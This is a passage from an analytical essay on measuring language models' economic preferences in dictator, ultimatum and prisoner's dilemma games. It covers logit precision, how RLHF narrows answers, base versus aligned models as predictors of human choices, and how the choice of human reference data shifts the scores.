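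The objectives that Chen and colleagues fitted are better evidence. The one fitted to GPT-3.5 implies that the model spends about 52 of its 100 points on itself when both players' payoffs cost the same, and about 34 when its own payoff costs twice as much as the other player's. The corresponding figures for people are 82 and 77. So in the standard version, GPT-3.5 responded to prices and was not just splitting its points equally.

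Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 fell back on an equal split when the price wording was unfamiliar. This can only be part of the explanation, because an exact equal split of either points or payoffs would have scored 1. The model must also have departed from an equal split erratically.

The index only partly shows whether a player is a satisficer. The dictator in the example received at least 20 points both times, so a satisficer content with 20 could have made those contradictory choices. But a satisficer who always keeps half the tokens never makes contradictory choices. A low index is therefore evidence against a single well-behaved objective, but it doesn't follow that a player with a high index is a maximizer, since a satisficer with a steady habit could also score high.

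A high index does not require much thought either. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that these worms choose as if maximizing utility, and notes that passing the test neither requires nor proves reasoning. The tasks are also easy. Andrews points out that the GPT-3.5 test involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, and suggests that richer problems would be more demanding. Even then, a consistent player need not push anything to an extreme. A player who always splits equally has a perfect index but scores at most half a bit of optimization for own payoff in the dictator game. Andrews adds that a player can consistently pursue a terrible objective.

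### How sharply choices follow an objective

The efficiency index treats every choice as deliberate. The logit model, which Mei and colleagues used for their second estimate of the weight on own payoff, allows for noise. In its general form, the probability of choosing option *k* is

P(*k*) = exp(λ*U*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(λ*U*ⱼ).

Here *U* is the objective and λ is the choice precision. If λ is zero, every option is equally likely. As λ grows, the player comes closer to always taking the best option.

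For example, a dictator who cares only about their own payoff might choose between keeping $100 and splitting it equally. Keeping everything pays $50 more, so the odds of choosing it are exp(50λ) to 1. The dictator keeps everything 73% of the time if λ = 0.02 per dollar, and more than 99% of the time if λ = 0.1.

Like ChatGPT-4's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma, the 73% rate fits several combinations of objective and precision. If the player puts weight *b* on their own payoff and 1 − *b* on the other player's, keeping everything is worth 100*b*, against 50 for the equal split. Three quite different players make the same choices in this game, but most of them behave differently if the $50 gift triples to $150 on the way:

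| Weight on own payoff (*b*) | Precision (λ, per dollar) | Keeps everything, ordinary gift | Keeps everything, tripled gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 73% | 5% |
| 0.51 | 1 | 73% | 0% |

The precision λ can be calculated from choices in both games. If *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the natural logarithms of the odds of keeping everything in the ordinary and tripled games, then λ = (2*L*₁ − *L*₂)/50, and *b* follows from either game. This assumes that the objective and the precision are the same in both games, which is doubtful for models whose choices shift with the wording.

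Estimating λ also requires answers that vary. If a model keeps everything in 30 out of 30 ordinary games, the odds of it keeping everything in any one game are probably at least 9.5 to 1. For a model that cares only about its own payoff, that puts λ at 0.045 or more, but the data give no upper limit for λ.

The units also matter, because only the product of λ and *U* affects the choices. A precision of 0.1 when money is measured in dollars is the same as 0.001 when it is measured in cents, so comparing two players requires a common scale. Abels and colleagues fixed the scale by making the sizes of the weights on money, equality and the environment add up to 1. They also repeated 100 scenarios per game ten times each to see how much a model's answers varied. But their statistical method assumed from the start that choices are probably quite precise, so where the data are weak, the estimates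 partly reflect that assumption.

### Precision estimates for twelve models

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated the objective and the precision from choices between investments. Each option had a stated expected return and risk, and the model answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. For open models, they read the internal scores a model uses to pick its next word, and for the others they used repeated answers. The last column below, calculated from their estimates, shows how often a model would choose an investment worth one percentage point more than the alternative, after adjusting for risk.

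| Model | Precision per percentage point | Chooses the better option |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.284 | 57% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.311 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 59% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.632 | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 74% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 81% |

The two Qwen3 models have about the same estimated aversion to risk, but the larger one is twice as precise. They seem to share an objective and differ in how consistently they follow it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is less precise than the much smaller Qwen3 8B, so precision doesn't measure general ability. Precision also depends on the temperature, which was 1 for these estimates. Halving it would double the precision without making the model any better at judging investments.

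Buchanan and Foster did not give the same choices to people, so these figures can't be ranked against a human distribution.

The logit model also describes these systems imperfectly. When both investments were identical, nine of the twelve language models chose by position about 95% of the time or more. This consistency looks like precision but has nothing to do with returns, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders to remove the effect. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than the other two also changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other, which the logit formula does not allow.

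Reasoning can make a model switch between options much more sharply. In the experiments by Tak and colleagues, a small Qwen3 model that used reasoning switched almost completely from a sure amount to a gamble once the gamble had the higher expected value. But when the prompt told the model to feel fear, it hardly ever gambled, even when the gamble paid more on average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) advises using revealed-preference results to diagnose a particular system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function.

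A similar instability helps explain why the preferences that Abels and colleagues fitted to allocation tasks poorly predicted choices in social dilemmas. All three models weighted the other player's money about as much as their own in the allocation tasks, which included sharing budgets modeled on Andreoni and Miller's, but gave it almost no weight in the dilemmas.

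## Why chat-tuned models vary less than people

ChatGPT-4 split the money equally in all 30 of its dictator games, while about a third of people gave nothing and a fifth gave half. Post-training can make a model this uniform even if its answers originally varied as much as people's and the people rating them only slightly prefer an equal split.

### How reward training narrows the answers

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a base model on examples of good answers. The resulting model writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, and human raters pick the better answer in each pair. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*, so that the share of raters who prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

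exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)).

If 60% of raters prefer answer 1, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

In the last step, training raises the model's average reward but penalizes it for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(*y*) be the starting model's probability of giving answer *y*, and π(*y*) the trained model's. Training maximizes

Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)).

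The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, and β sets how much it counts. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total, so *r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the full derivation and describes the result as "exponentially tilting" the starting model by the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

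Suppose the starting model in the dictator game gives $0 in 34% of its answers, $25 in 45% and $50 in 21%. These shares roughly follow the human data if every gift other than $0 or $50 is counted as $25. Suppose also that 60% of raters prefer a $25 gift to nothing, and 60% prefer $50 to $25. Each $25 step towards an equal split then adds 0.41 to the reward.

| Model | Gives $0 | Gives $25 | Gives $50 |
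|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34% | 45% | 21% |
| Trained, β = 1 | 23% | 45% | 32% |
| Trained, β = 0.5 | 14% | 42% | 44% |
| Trained, β = 0.1 | under 0.1% | 3.6% | 96.4% |
| Trained, β = 0.05 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

With β = 0.1, the model has about a one-in-three chance of splitting equally 30 times in a row, and with β = 0.05 the chance is 98%. Yet under the same reward model, 31% of the raters would prefer giving nothing to giving $50.

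Without any penalty, the model would always give the answer with the highest reward. Xiao and colleagues point out that it would do this even if only 51% of people preferred that answer. Korbak and colleagues add that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Even with the usual penalty, a model can, in extreme cases, virtually disregard minority preferences, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse.

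GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the training objective causes the narrowing, whichever algorithm developers use. They also point out that answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities as in the starting model, so an unusual answer stays unusual even when raters like it as much as a common one. If raters liked a $40 gift as much as a $50 gift, but the starting model gave $50 ten times as often, the trained model would too, at any value of β.

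Changing the training objective makes models' answers more varied. Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, which reduced the mismatch between the model's answers and the raters' preferences by 29% in one small model and 41% in another. GX-Chen and colleagues raised the reward for good answers that the starting model rarely gives, which made answers more diverse without lowering their quality.

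The formula describes an ideal end point that real training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early, which also keeps the model close to its starting point. It treats results about the ideal end point as only suggestive of what happens in practice. Applying the formula to ChatGPT-4 also requires assuming that a preference for fair-sounding answers carried over from other prompts, since Mei and colleagues knew of no evidence that OpenAI had tuned the model for these games.

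### Approval in training and payoffs in the game

The reward in this formula is a score given to a piece of text during training, and it is unrelated to the dollars in the game. When a researcher later asks the model to divide $100, the model gets no reward for its answer, which it draws from the probabilities it learned in training.

Strong selection can therefore happen in training without the model seeking any payoff when it plays. In the example, an equal split scores log₂(1/0.21), or 2.3 bits, for equality when the starting model is the reference distribution. That selection happened in training, and the trained model may get the same score by repeating a learned answer without comparing payoffs.

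The formula also closely resembles the logit model, with the reward in place of the objective *U* and 1/β in place of the choice precision λ. The main difference is that the starting probabilities give some answers an advantage. A high precision estimated from a chat-tuned model's choices may therefore come from a weak penalty in training or strong agreement among raters, rather than a careful comparison of the options.

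A model could still seek a payoff during the game. Training that rewards good answers to many different problems could well produce a model that compares payoffs, because doing so helps it find good answers. In the ordinary dictator game, a model that has learned "give half" and one that has learned to equalize payoffs would both give half, and raters would approve of both. If every dollar given away were tripled, the first would still give half, while the second would give a quarter.

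### Predicting what people do

If post-training moves a model towards answers that people approve of, its base model may be a better guide to what people actually do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested this with 120 pairs of open models, each made up of a base model and a post-trained, or "aligned", model from the same developer.

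The main test used 10,050 human decisions from games with several rounds. People accepted or rejected offers in bargaining and price negotiations, decided whether to believe a seller who might be bluffing, or played two repeated matrix games, one of them the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers gave each model the game up to the point of a person's decision and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. In each pair of models, the winner was the one whose probabilities correlated better with what people did. The researchers excluded pairs if neither model predicted well or if either put too much probability on words that were not valid choices.

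| Setting | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons with aligned models in the repeated games. They still won by about five to one when both models received identical prompts, so differences in prompt format don't explain the result. Aligned models did better in one-shot games and lotteries. They also won the first round of bargaining by 61 comparisons to 32, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

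Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training favors normative behavior, meaning what people think one should do. In repeated games people bluff, retaliate and return favors, and raters may not approve of all of this. In one-shot games, people's choices were closer to the textbook solution, with a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Aligned models' predictions also correlated more strongly with this equilibrium than base models' did, averaging 0.41 compared with 0.28. Another possible reason is that one-shot games are common in textbooks, and so in the training data.

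These results concern how well models predict people's choices. A model that predicts people well could use that knowledge to play quite differently from them. The models in this experiment never played a full game themselves, so a base model's 213 wins don't mean that it would bargain or cooperate like a person.

These results are also only indirect evidence of narrowing. Shapira and colleagues attribute the base models' advantage to the exponential formula, but correlation does not measure how varied a model's answers are. A model that gives acceptance probabilities of 45% and 55% gets the same correlation as one that gives 10% and 90% for the same decisions. The 235 comparisons are also not independent, because many models belong to the same family and predict the same decisions. The direction of the result is still convincing, since it held in all 23 model families.

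### A wider comparison, and the role of determinism

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used a score that does penalize overconfidence, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the response a person actually made. Lower scores are better. The dataset, Psych-201, contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology and economics experiments.

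Suppose 60% of people choose option A and 40% choose B. A model that predicts these shares has an average score of 0.67. A model that gives A a probability of 99% does worse, scoring 1.85, even though both models give A the higher probability. A model could therefore score badly simply because its answers are too uniform.

Every kind of post-training made models less human-like on this measure. The average gap between a base model and its post-trained version was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These effects are small by the usual standards, but the base model was more human-like in almost every comparison. Training on human approval cannot be the only cause, because developers train reasoning models largely to produce correct answers.

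The gap has also grown in newer models from Alibaba's Qwen family:

| Generation | Gap between base and instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Over the same generations, the base models became better at predicting people, so newer post-training seems to move models further from human behavior. However, this trend comes from a single model family.

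Binz and colleagues also measured accuracy, the share of human choices that matched the model's most likely choice, to check whether uniform answers explain the whole gap. If post-training only made the models' most likely choices even more likely, accuracy would stay the same or improve. It fell, so post-training must also have changed which choices were most likely. The exponential formula allows for both effects. In the dictator example, the starting model's most common gift is $25, and the trained model with β = 0.1 has a different most common gift and a narrower spread.

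Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models did worse in every domain, including risky choice, whereas Shapira and colleagues found that aligned models predicted lottery choices better. The studies' different scoring methods may explain part of this conflict, because a model that ranks the lotteries correctly but gives probabilities that are much too extreme can have a good correlation and a poor probability score. The experiments and models also differed.

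Post-training does not have to make a model less human-like. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model trained further on human choices from psychology experiments. On tasks outside its training data, it predicted people better than it had before the further training, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This suggests that when post-training makes a model less human-like, the cause is what developers trained it to do.

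### Internal features that change giving

A model that almost always splits equally can still behave selfishly when prompted to. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied what inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small post-trained model, controls how much it gives in the dictator game. With a neutral prompt, the model gave 46.4% of the money on average. It gave 49.1% with a prompt describing it as a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% with one describing it as "selfish".

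The researchers used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler signals called features. They picked out 2,048 features that differed consistently between the generous and selfish prompts, about 0.024% of the total. Some promoted words such as "split" and "equal", but about twice as many promoted words such as "zero" and "minimal".

To test whether the features affected the gifts, Zhang and colleagues kept the generous prompt but replaced the activity of some features with the values they had under the selfish prompt. Replacing the 328 features most associated with multi-step reasoning lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing the same number of randomly selected features from the rest of the candidate set lowered it by 0.6 points.

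They then combined the useful features into a single adjustment and applied it to neutral prompts. Depending on its direction, the adjustment moved gifts towards an equal split or towards zero. It also worked in other games. As an investor in the trust game, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money, but it sent 43.2% when adjusted towards generosity and 2.8% when adjusted towards selfishness. Its answers to three number puzzles unrelated to sharing hardly changed.

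The experiment shows that these features influence how much the model gives and that they carry over between games. They may represent a weight on the other player's payoff. They could also be a signal for playing a generous character, since the researchers found them by changing the word "generous" to "selfish". The researchers did not run the experiment on the base version of the model, so the features may have existed before post-training. In that case, post-training may mainly have changed how strongly the model uses them.

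### Systems that reproduce the human spread

Some researchers who want to simulate people have tried to restore the variation that chat-tuned models lack by giving the same model many different descriptions of a person. Jackson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play characters whose traits were rated from 1 to 5. They found that varying only three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) was enough to match human choices closely across ten game roles.

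Longer descriptions of a person don't necessarily make a model's simulated choices more human-like. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built profiles from records of earlier human play and used them to simulate new people under new rules. In public goods, bargaining and 11–20 games, simulations using profiles with one well-chosen feature came closer to the human distribution than those using no profile or a general-purpose persona. Adding more features brought no clear benefit, and profiles taken from a different type of game sometimes made predictions worse than using no profile.

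Jackson and colleagues also fitted traits to individual people from their play in several games. These traits predicted almost everyone's choices well, relative to a machine-learning benchmark, in a game not used for the fitting. Background information seems much less useful. Binz and colleagues found that adding a participant's age, nationality and other details to the prompt hardly improved predictions of that person's responses. A set of personas built from such details can therefore vary about as much as real people do, even if the individual personas don't match real people well.

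Decision models return a probability for each option in one step, without writing an answer. Saxena and colleagues divided the possible amounts in each economic game into ten ranges. They found that the four leading decision models came closer than language models to the spread of human choices but were worse at matching the most common human choice.

The decision models look less impressive beside a simple baseline that gives all ten ranges the same probability. The differences below are in Wasserstein distance, as a percentage of the range of possible amounts. When Perplexity's decision model chose from a plain list of options, it was between 10.5 and 19.9 points closer to people than the language models were, but only 2.4 points closer than the baseline. Another leading model, Jev, was 7.2 points farther from people than the baseline. Human choices in some of these games vary so much that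 picking at random comes close to matching them. The decision models did beat the baseline at matching the most common human choice, so they had learned something about people beyond how much their choices vary.

### Matching a population and optimizing

The random baseline matches the human spread fairly well without optimizing anything, but a group of perfect maximizers with different goals can match it too. In the dictator example, the 34% who give nothing could be maximizing their own payoff, the 21% who give $50 could be maximizing equality, and the 45% who give $25 could be maximizing a mixture of money and fairness. A single model that picked one of the three gifts at random with those probabilities would produce the same distribution.

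Bits of optimization cannot separate these cases either when people are the reference distribution. The measure is −log₂ of the share of people who do at least as well on an objective. For a randomly drawn person, that share is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1 if there are no ties, so the measure averages 1/ln 2, or 1.44 bits. Ties lower the average. A model that matches the human distribution perfectly therefore averages at most 1.44 bits on any objective. In the dictator example, the average is 0.7 bits for both own payoff and equality, whether the choices come from determined maximizers or from a random draw.

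A wide spread of choices is more informative when it comes from one model answering the same prompt repeatedly than when it comes from different personas. A strict maximizer always chooses the best option if there is only one, so varied answers to the same prompt rule out such a maximizer. They don't rule out a joint-payoff maximizer in the dictator game, where every gift yields the same total. A spread across personas rules out neither, because each persona could be making the same choice every time.

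Saxena and colleagues' third experiment shows how a population can differ from its members. It uses data from a field experiment in which applicants for call-center work chose between an ordinary office job and an alternative, such as working from home, at different wages. The share choosing each job changed gradually as the wage gap changed. The leading decision models reproduced this gradual change, while the language models mostly switched abruptly from one job to the other.

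Although the abrupt switch matches the whole group of applicants less closely, it may be closer to how a single applicant would choose. Suppose each applicant will work from home for any pay cut up to a personal limit, and the limits range from nothing to $5 an hour. Each applicant then switches sharply at their own limit, but the share working from home falls smoothly as the pay cut grows. A decision model that gives each job a 50% chance at a cut of $2.50 describes this group well, even though no applicant in it chooses at random. In the actual experiment, each applicant chose only once, so the data can't show how sharply any one of them would have switched.

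## How the human reference shifts with players, stakes and framing

Studies of language models have used at least three figures for how often people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In the MobLab data of Mei and colleagues, 45.1% of people cooperated in the first of five rounds. Affonso uses an average of about 37% from one-shot games, and Bin Tareaf uses a range of 20% to 50% across studies. Both cite Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), a meta-analysis of 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants, so their figures are not independent.

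Suppose a model cooperates 40% of the time, about as often as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Affonso's games. The table shows its average score in bits, assuming cooperation always raises the joint payoff.

| Human reference | People who cooperate | Model compared with people | Bits for joint payoff | Bits for own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 20% | More cooperative | 0.93 | 0.19 |
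| One-shot average | 37% | More cooperative | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| MobLab | 45.1% | Less cooperative | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Top of the range | 50% | Less cooperative | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The model seems to pursue the joint payoff more than its own when its choices are compared with the one-shot average, but it seems to do the opposite when the same choices are compared with MobLab.

The human range depends on which studies it includes. In an older collection of 37 studies, cooperation ran from 5% to 96.9%, with an average of 47.4%. Six of Bin Tareaf's twelve models fall inside that range, while none fall inside the narrower one. However, the older range is so wide that falling inside it is little evidence that a model cooperates as people do.

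### Payoffs and players

Some of the variation comes from the payoffs. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) designed eight versions of the game. Mutual cooperation always paid 500 points, while the other payoffs varied. Students in Nottingham and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played all eight and learned the results only at the end. In a second experiment, each worker played only one version.

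| Players | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest | Average over the eight games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162 students, all games | 28% | 49% | 37% |
| 160 online workers, all games | 40% | 60% | 49% |
| 1,609 online workers, one game each | 47% | 64% | 55% |

The model that cooperates 40% of the time would cooperate more than the students and less than the workers. In six of the eight games in the last row, more than half of the people cooperated, so those groups would fall outside Bin Tareaf's human range.

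The most robust finding was that people cooperate more when mutual cooperation pays much more than mutual defection. Gächter and colleagues measure this gain as a share of the payoff from mutual cooperation. It is 0.25 in MobLab's game, which pays $400 for mutual cooperation and $300 for mutual defection, and 0.67 in the game that both Affonso and Bin Tareaf used, where the payoffs are 3 and 1. The estimated effects imply that people would cooperate 6 to 17 percentage points more often in the second game, depending on the experiment, which would raise MobLab's 45.1% to between 51% and 62%. This rough extrapolation suggests that the MobLab figure is too low for those two studies.

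There is no agreed formula for such conversions. Mengel found that one-shot cooperation depends mainly on how much a cooperator loses if the partner defects. In her summary for the LSE, she attributes most failures to cooperate to fear of being exploited rather than to greed. Gächter and colleagues reanalyzed her data and found that the size of this potential loss had no significant effect in the 36 games where defecting always pays more and mutual cooperation gives the highest total. With so few games, a moderate effect could have gone undetected, but their own experiments didn't find one either.

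### Dictator gifts and ultimatum offers

The human reference is more stable for the dictator game, at least for selfish choices. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2024) collected instructions and results from experiments in 12 countries. The average gift in 94 standard versions was 30.6% of the money, close to the 28.3% in Christoph Engel's meta-analysis of 616 experiments. The table compares both sources with MobLab. The shares in its last row come from the 41 versions with a full distribution.

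| Human data | Average gift | Give nothing | Give half | Bits for giving nothing (own payoff) | Bits for giving half (equality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobLab | 25.7% | 33.9% | 20.6% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Engel | 28.3% | 36% | 17% | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Capraro and colleagues | 30.6% | 34.7% | 25.9% | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The score for keeping everything hardly changes, because about a third of people do so in all three datasets. The score for an equal split varies by more than half a bit across the datasets, so ChatGPT-4's $50 gift is harder to compare with human choices than a gift of nothing would be.

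The usual benchmark for the ultimatum game is a meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues. Affonso uses its average offer of 40% across 37 studies, and Bin Tareaf uses its rejection rate of 16%. These averages hide large differences between societies. When Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamalera of Indonesia. A model that offers half would be almost twice as generous as the average Machiguenga proposer and somewhat less generous than the average Lamalera proposer.

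The wording of the game also affects people's choices. Capraro and colleagues describe a dictator game with only two options, keeping everything or giving everything, in which the experimenters changed only the verb. When the instructions referred to "boosting" the other player, 5% of people made the altruistic choice. When the selfish option was to "steal", 29% did. The altruistic choice scores 4.3 bits for the partner's payoff under the first wording and 1.8 under the second. A researcher who gives a model one wording and compares its choices with human data from the other could mistake the effect of a verb for a difference between models and people.

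### Being watched, and being allowed to take

Dictators may also give because somebody is watching. In some experiments, giving fell by about half when not even the experimenter could tell who had given what. This explanation is disputed, and Bolton, Katok and Zwick note that observation by the experimenter has explained giving only weakly.

The result was more extreme when people did not know they were in an experiment. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes a study in which people had some chips and a chance to share them with a stranger who was secretly working with the researchers. None of the 60 people gave any away. Measured against this group, keeping everything scores 0 bits for own payoff, because everyone did it. An equal split scores at least 4.3 bits for equality, because with 95% confidence fewer than about 5% of such people would share. The article cautions against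 making too much of one study in one population.

A chatbot given the standard instructions is in a situation more like the laboratory than the street, because the text looks like an experiment. Its choices there may not predict what it does when a similar decision comes up during a real task, just as the laboratory gifts would not have predicted what those 60 people did.

Changing the available options has a similarly large effect. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) studied nearly 200 dictators and let some of them take money from the other player as well as give it. Far fewer gave anything when they could also take. Even then, they did not always choose the most selfish outcome. In the eight versions with a taking option that Capraro and colleagues collected, the average gift was −16.7%, so on average people took money.

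A preference over the two players' payoffs has trouble explaining why fewer dictators give when they can also take. Suppose a dictator most prefers to give $25 and likes other outcomes less the further they are from that gift. Giving $25 is still the best choice when taking becomes possible, so the dictator should still give it. People who gave nothing might start to take, but the number of givers should not fall. *Dictator game giving* (Bardsley, 2008) also found that a taking option can reverse people's generosity, and suggests two explanations. Giving may be a product of the experiment itself, or people may judge each option against the others on offer. Under the second explanation, giving nothing seems mean when it is the least generous option, but decent when the dictator could have taken money.

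Engel's meta-analysis reported no significant effect of the taking option, but a later reanalysis that corrected how the option was coded did find one, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications. The rest of Engel's results held up.

Giving zero dollars earns the highest possible payoff in the standard game. When taking is allowed, every person who takes money earns more than that, so a model that still gives nothing ranks lower on own payoff. The taking option also helps separate two kinds of model that both give nothing in the standard game. With taking allowed, a model that follows the rule "keep what is yours" would still give nothing, while one that maximizes its own payoff would take as much as it could.

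### Choosing for oneself, hypothetically or for a client

The amount of money seems to affect people's choices less than the wording or the options do. People tend to give a smaller share of larger sums, but Gächter and colleagues cite experiments in which results in public goods and trust games stayed much the same at higher stakes. The harder problem is that a model has no use for money. A person who keeps $100 can spend it, and a student playing for imaginary money at least knows what having $100 is like, but a model's "own payoff" in these studies is the number that the prompt assigns to it.

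The closest human match for a chatbot in the usual experiment is probably someone who plays for no money, as many MobLab players did. Their average gift of 25.7% is close to Engel's 28.3%, which suggests that payment may not change the average much, although the two groups also differ in other ways.

When a model negotiates or divides money for a customer, the payoff belongs to a real person, and maximizing it is a reasonable objective. The matching human reference is a person handling somebody else's money, which none of the references above covers. Acting for someone else could change choices a lot. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiments, for instance, Llama 3.3 70B offered far less as an adviser than as a player.

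*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* investigated what people think a language model should do when it decides on someone's behalf. In September 2025, 1,153 adults in the United Kingdom rated how appropriate each of the eleven whole-pound splits of £10 was in a dictator game. For half of them, the dictator was a person, and for the other half, it was a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, so their answers show what they believed others consider appropriate.

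An equal split had the highest average rating in both groups. But people rated every gift from nothing to £7 (eight of the eleven options) as less appropriate when a model made it than when a person did. They rated the model's equal split about 0.2 points lower on a scale from −1 to 1, and the gap was larger for divisions that favored the dictator. Nearly twice as many people gave their highest rating to handing over the whole £10 when a model was deciding as when a person was.

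These ratings suggest that people give an agent less license to be selfish than someone acting for themselves, even though the agent owes something to its client. They could also help explain why chat-tuned models give so much, if the people who rate answers during training hold similar views. However, participants judged the division from the outside, and a client might want something else. The study compares this to self-driving cars, which people think should sacrifice the driver to save more lives, even though they would not want to own such a car.

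In a second experiment, 1,505 adults in the United States judged how appropriate it is to reject an ultimatum offer. They did not consider a rejection by a model less appropriate than one by a person, but they found it more acceptable to reject a model's offer than a person's, mainly when the offer gave the responder more than half. A single "human norm" for the ultimatum game would leave out this difference, because the norm depends on which player is a machine.

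Both experiments measured people's opinions about choices rather than the choices people make. They therefore cannot provide the missing reference distribution of how much people would give away on a client's behalf.

### A better comparison

A stronger study would collect its own human data alongside the model's choices:

1. **Same game and role.** People and models get identical instructions, payoffs and options. Some decide for themselves with imaginary money and others decide for a client.
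2. **Same payment.** Nobody can pay a model, but in the client role the money goes to a third person. A human agent and a model can therefore both make decisions about real money for real clients.
3. **Repeated choices.** Each person plays several times, with different wordings and payoffs. Across the eight games of Gächter and colleagues, 67% of the students and 70% of the online workers switched between cooperating and defecting at least once, so a single choice is a poor guide to most people.
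4. **Several references, chosen in advance.** Researchers name the human groups and the objective before they see the model's choices. Bin Tareaf did this for the benchmarks and margins in SILICA, publishing them about three hours before the first run.
5. **A range of scores.** The result for each objective includes the lowest and highest score across the references.

In the games of Gächter and colleagues, cooperating always helps the partner, but its score for the partner's payoff depends on how many people cooperated. The score is 1.8 bits where 28% did and 0.6 bits where 64% did, so the range describes the result better than either number alone. Sampling error widens the range further. If half of 200 people cooperate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 57%, which corresponds to scores between 0.8 and 1.2 bits.

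Asking a language model to predict the missing human choices would be less expensive than collecting them, but the predictions can be inaccurate. Capraro and colleagues had GPT-4 predict choices in the standard dictator game. It correctly predicted that people would cluster at giving nothing, half and everything, but it put the average gift at 42.4% instead of 30.6%. It also predicted that 15.7% of people would give half, when 25.9% did. A reference built from its predictions would score an equal split at 2.7 bits for equality instead of 1.9. Newer models may predict better, but checking their predictions would still require human data of the same kind.

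### Can a shifting reference still rank models?

A defender of the current studies could reply that the exact human reference matters little if the aim is to compare models with one another, because an inaccurate reference would still put them in the right order.

This is right in the simplest case, where every model makes one fixed choice in the same game and the objective stays the same. Changing the human group then cannot reverse the models' order. A model that keeps $100 always does at least as well on own payoff as one that keeps $75, whoever the people are. The same holds for average scores when there are only two options, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But in these cases the order comes entirely from the objective, so one could rank the models without the human data, by how much they kept or how often they cooperated.

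The order can change when a model varies its answers among three or more options. Suppose model A always gives $25, and model B gives $0 half the time and $50 the other half. The table shows their average bits for own payoff against two invented groups of people.

| Group | Give $0 | Give $25 | Give $50 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34% | 45% | 21% | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Second | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.74 | 0.50 |

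Model B looks like the stronger optimizer beside the first group and model A beside the second, even though both keep $75 on average.

Adding up scores from several games has the same problem, because the reference determines how much each game counts. Defecting counts as 0.5 bits toward own payoff when the reference is the student games with the least cooperation, but 1.5 bits when it is the online game with the most. A model that defects but is generous in other games could therefore overtake one that does the opposite just because the researchers recruited different people.

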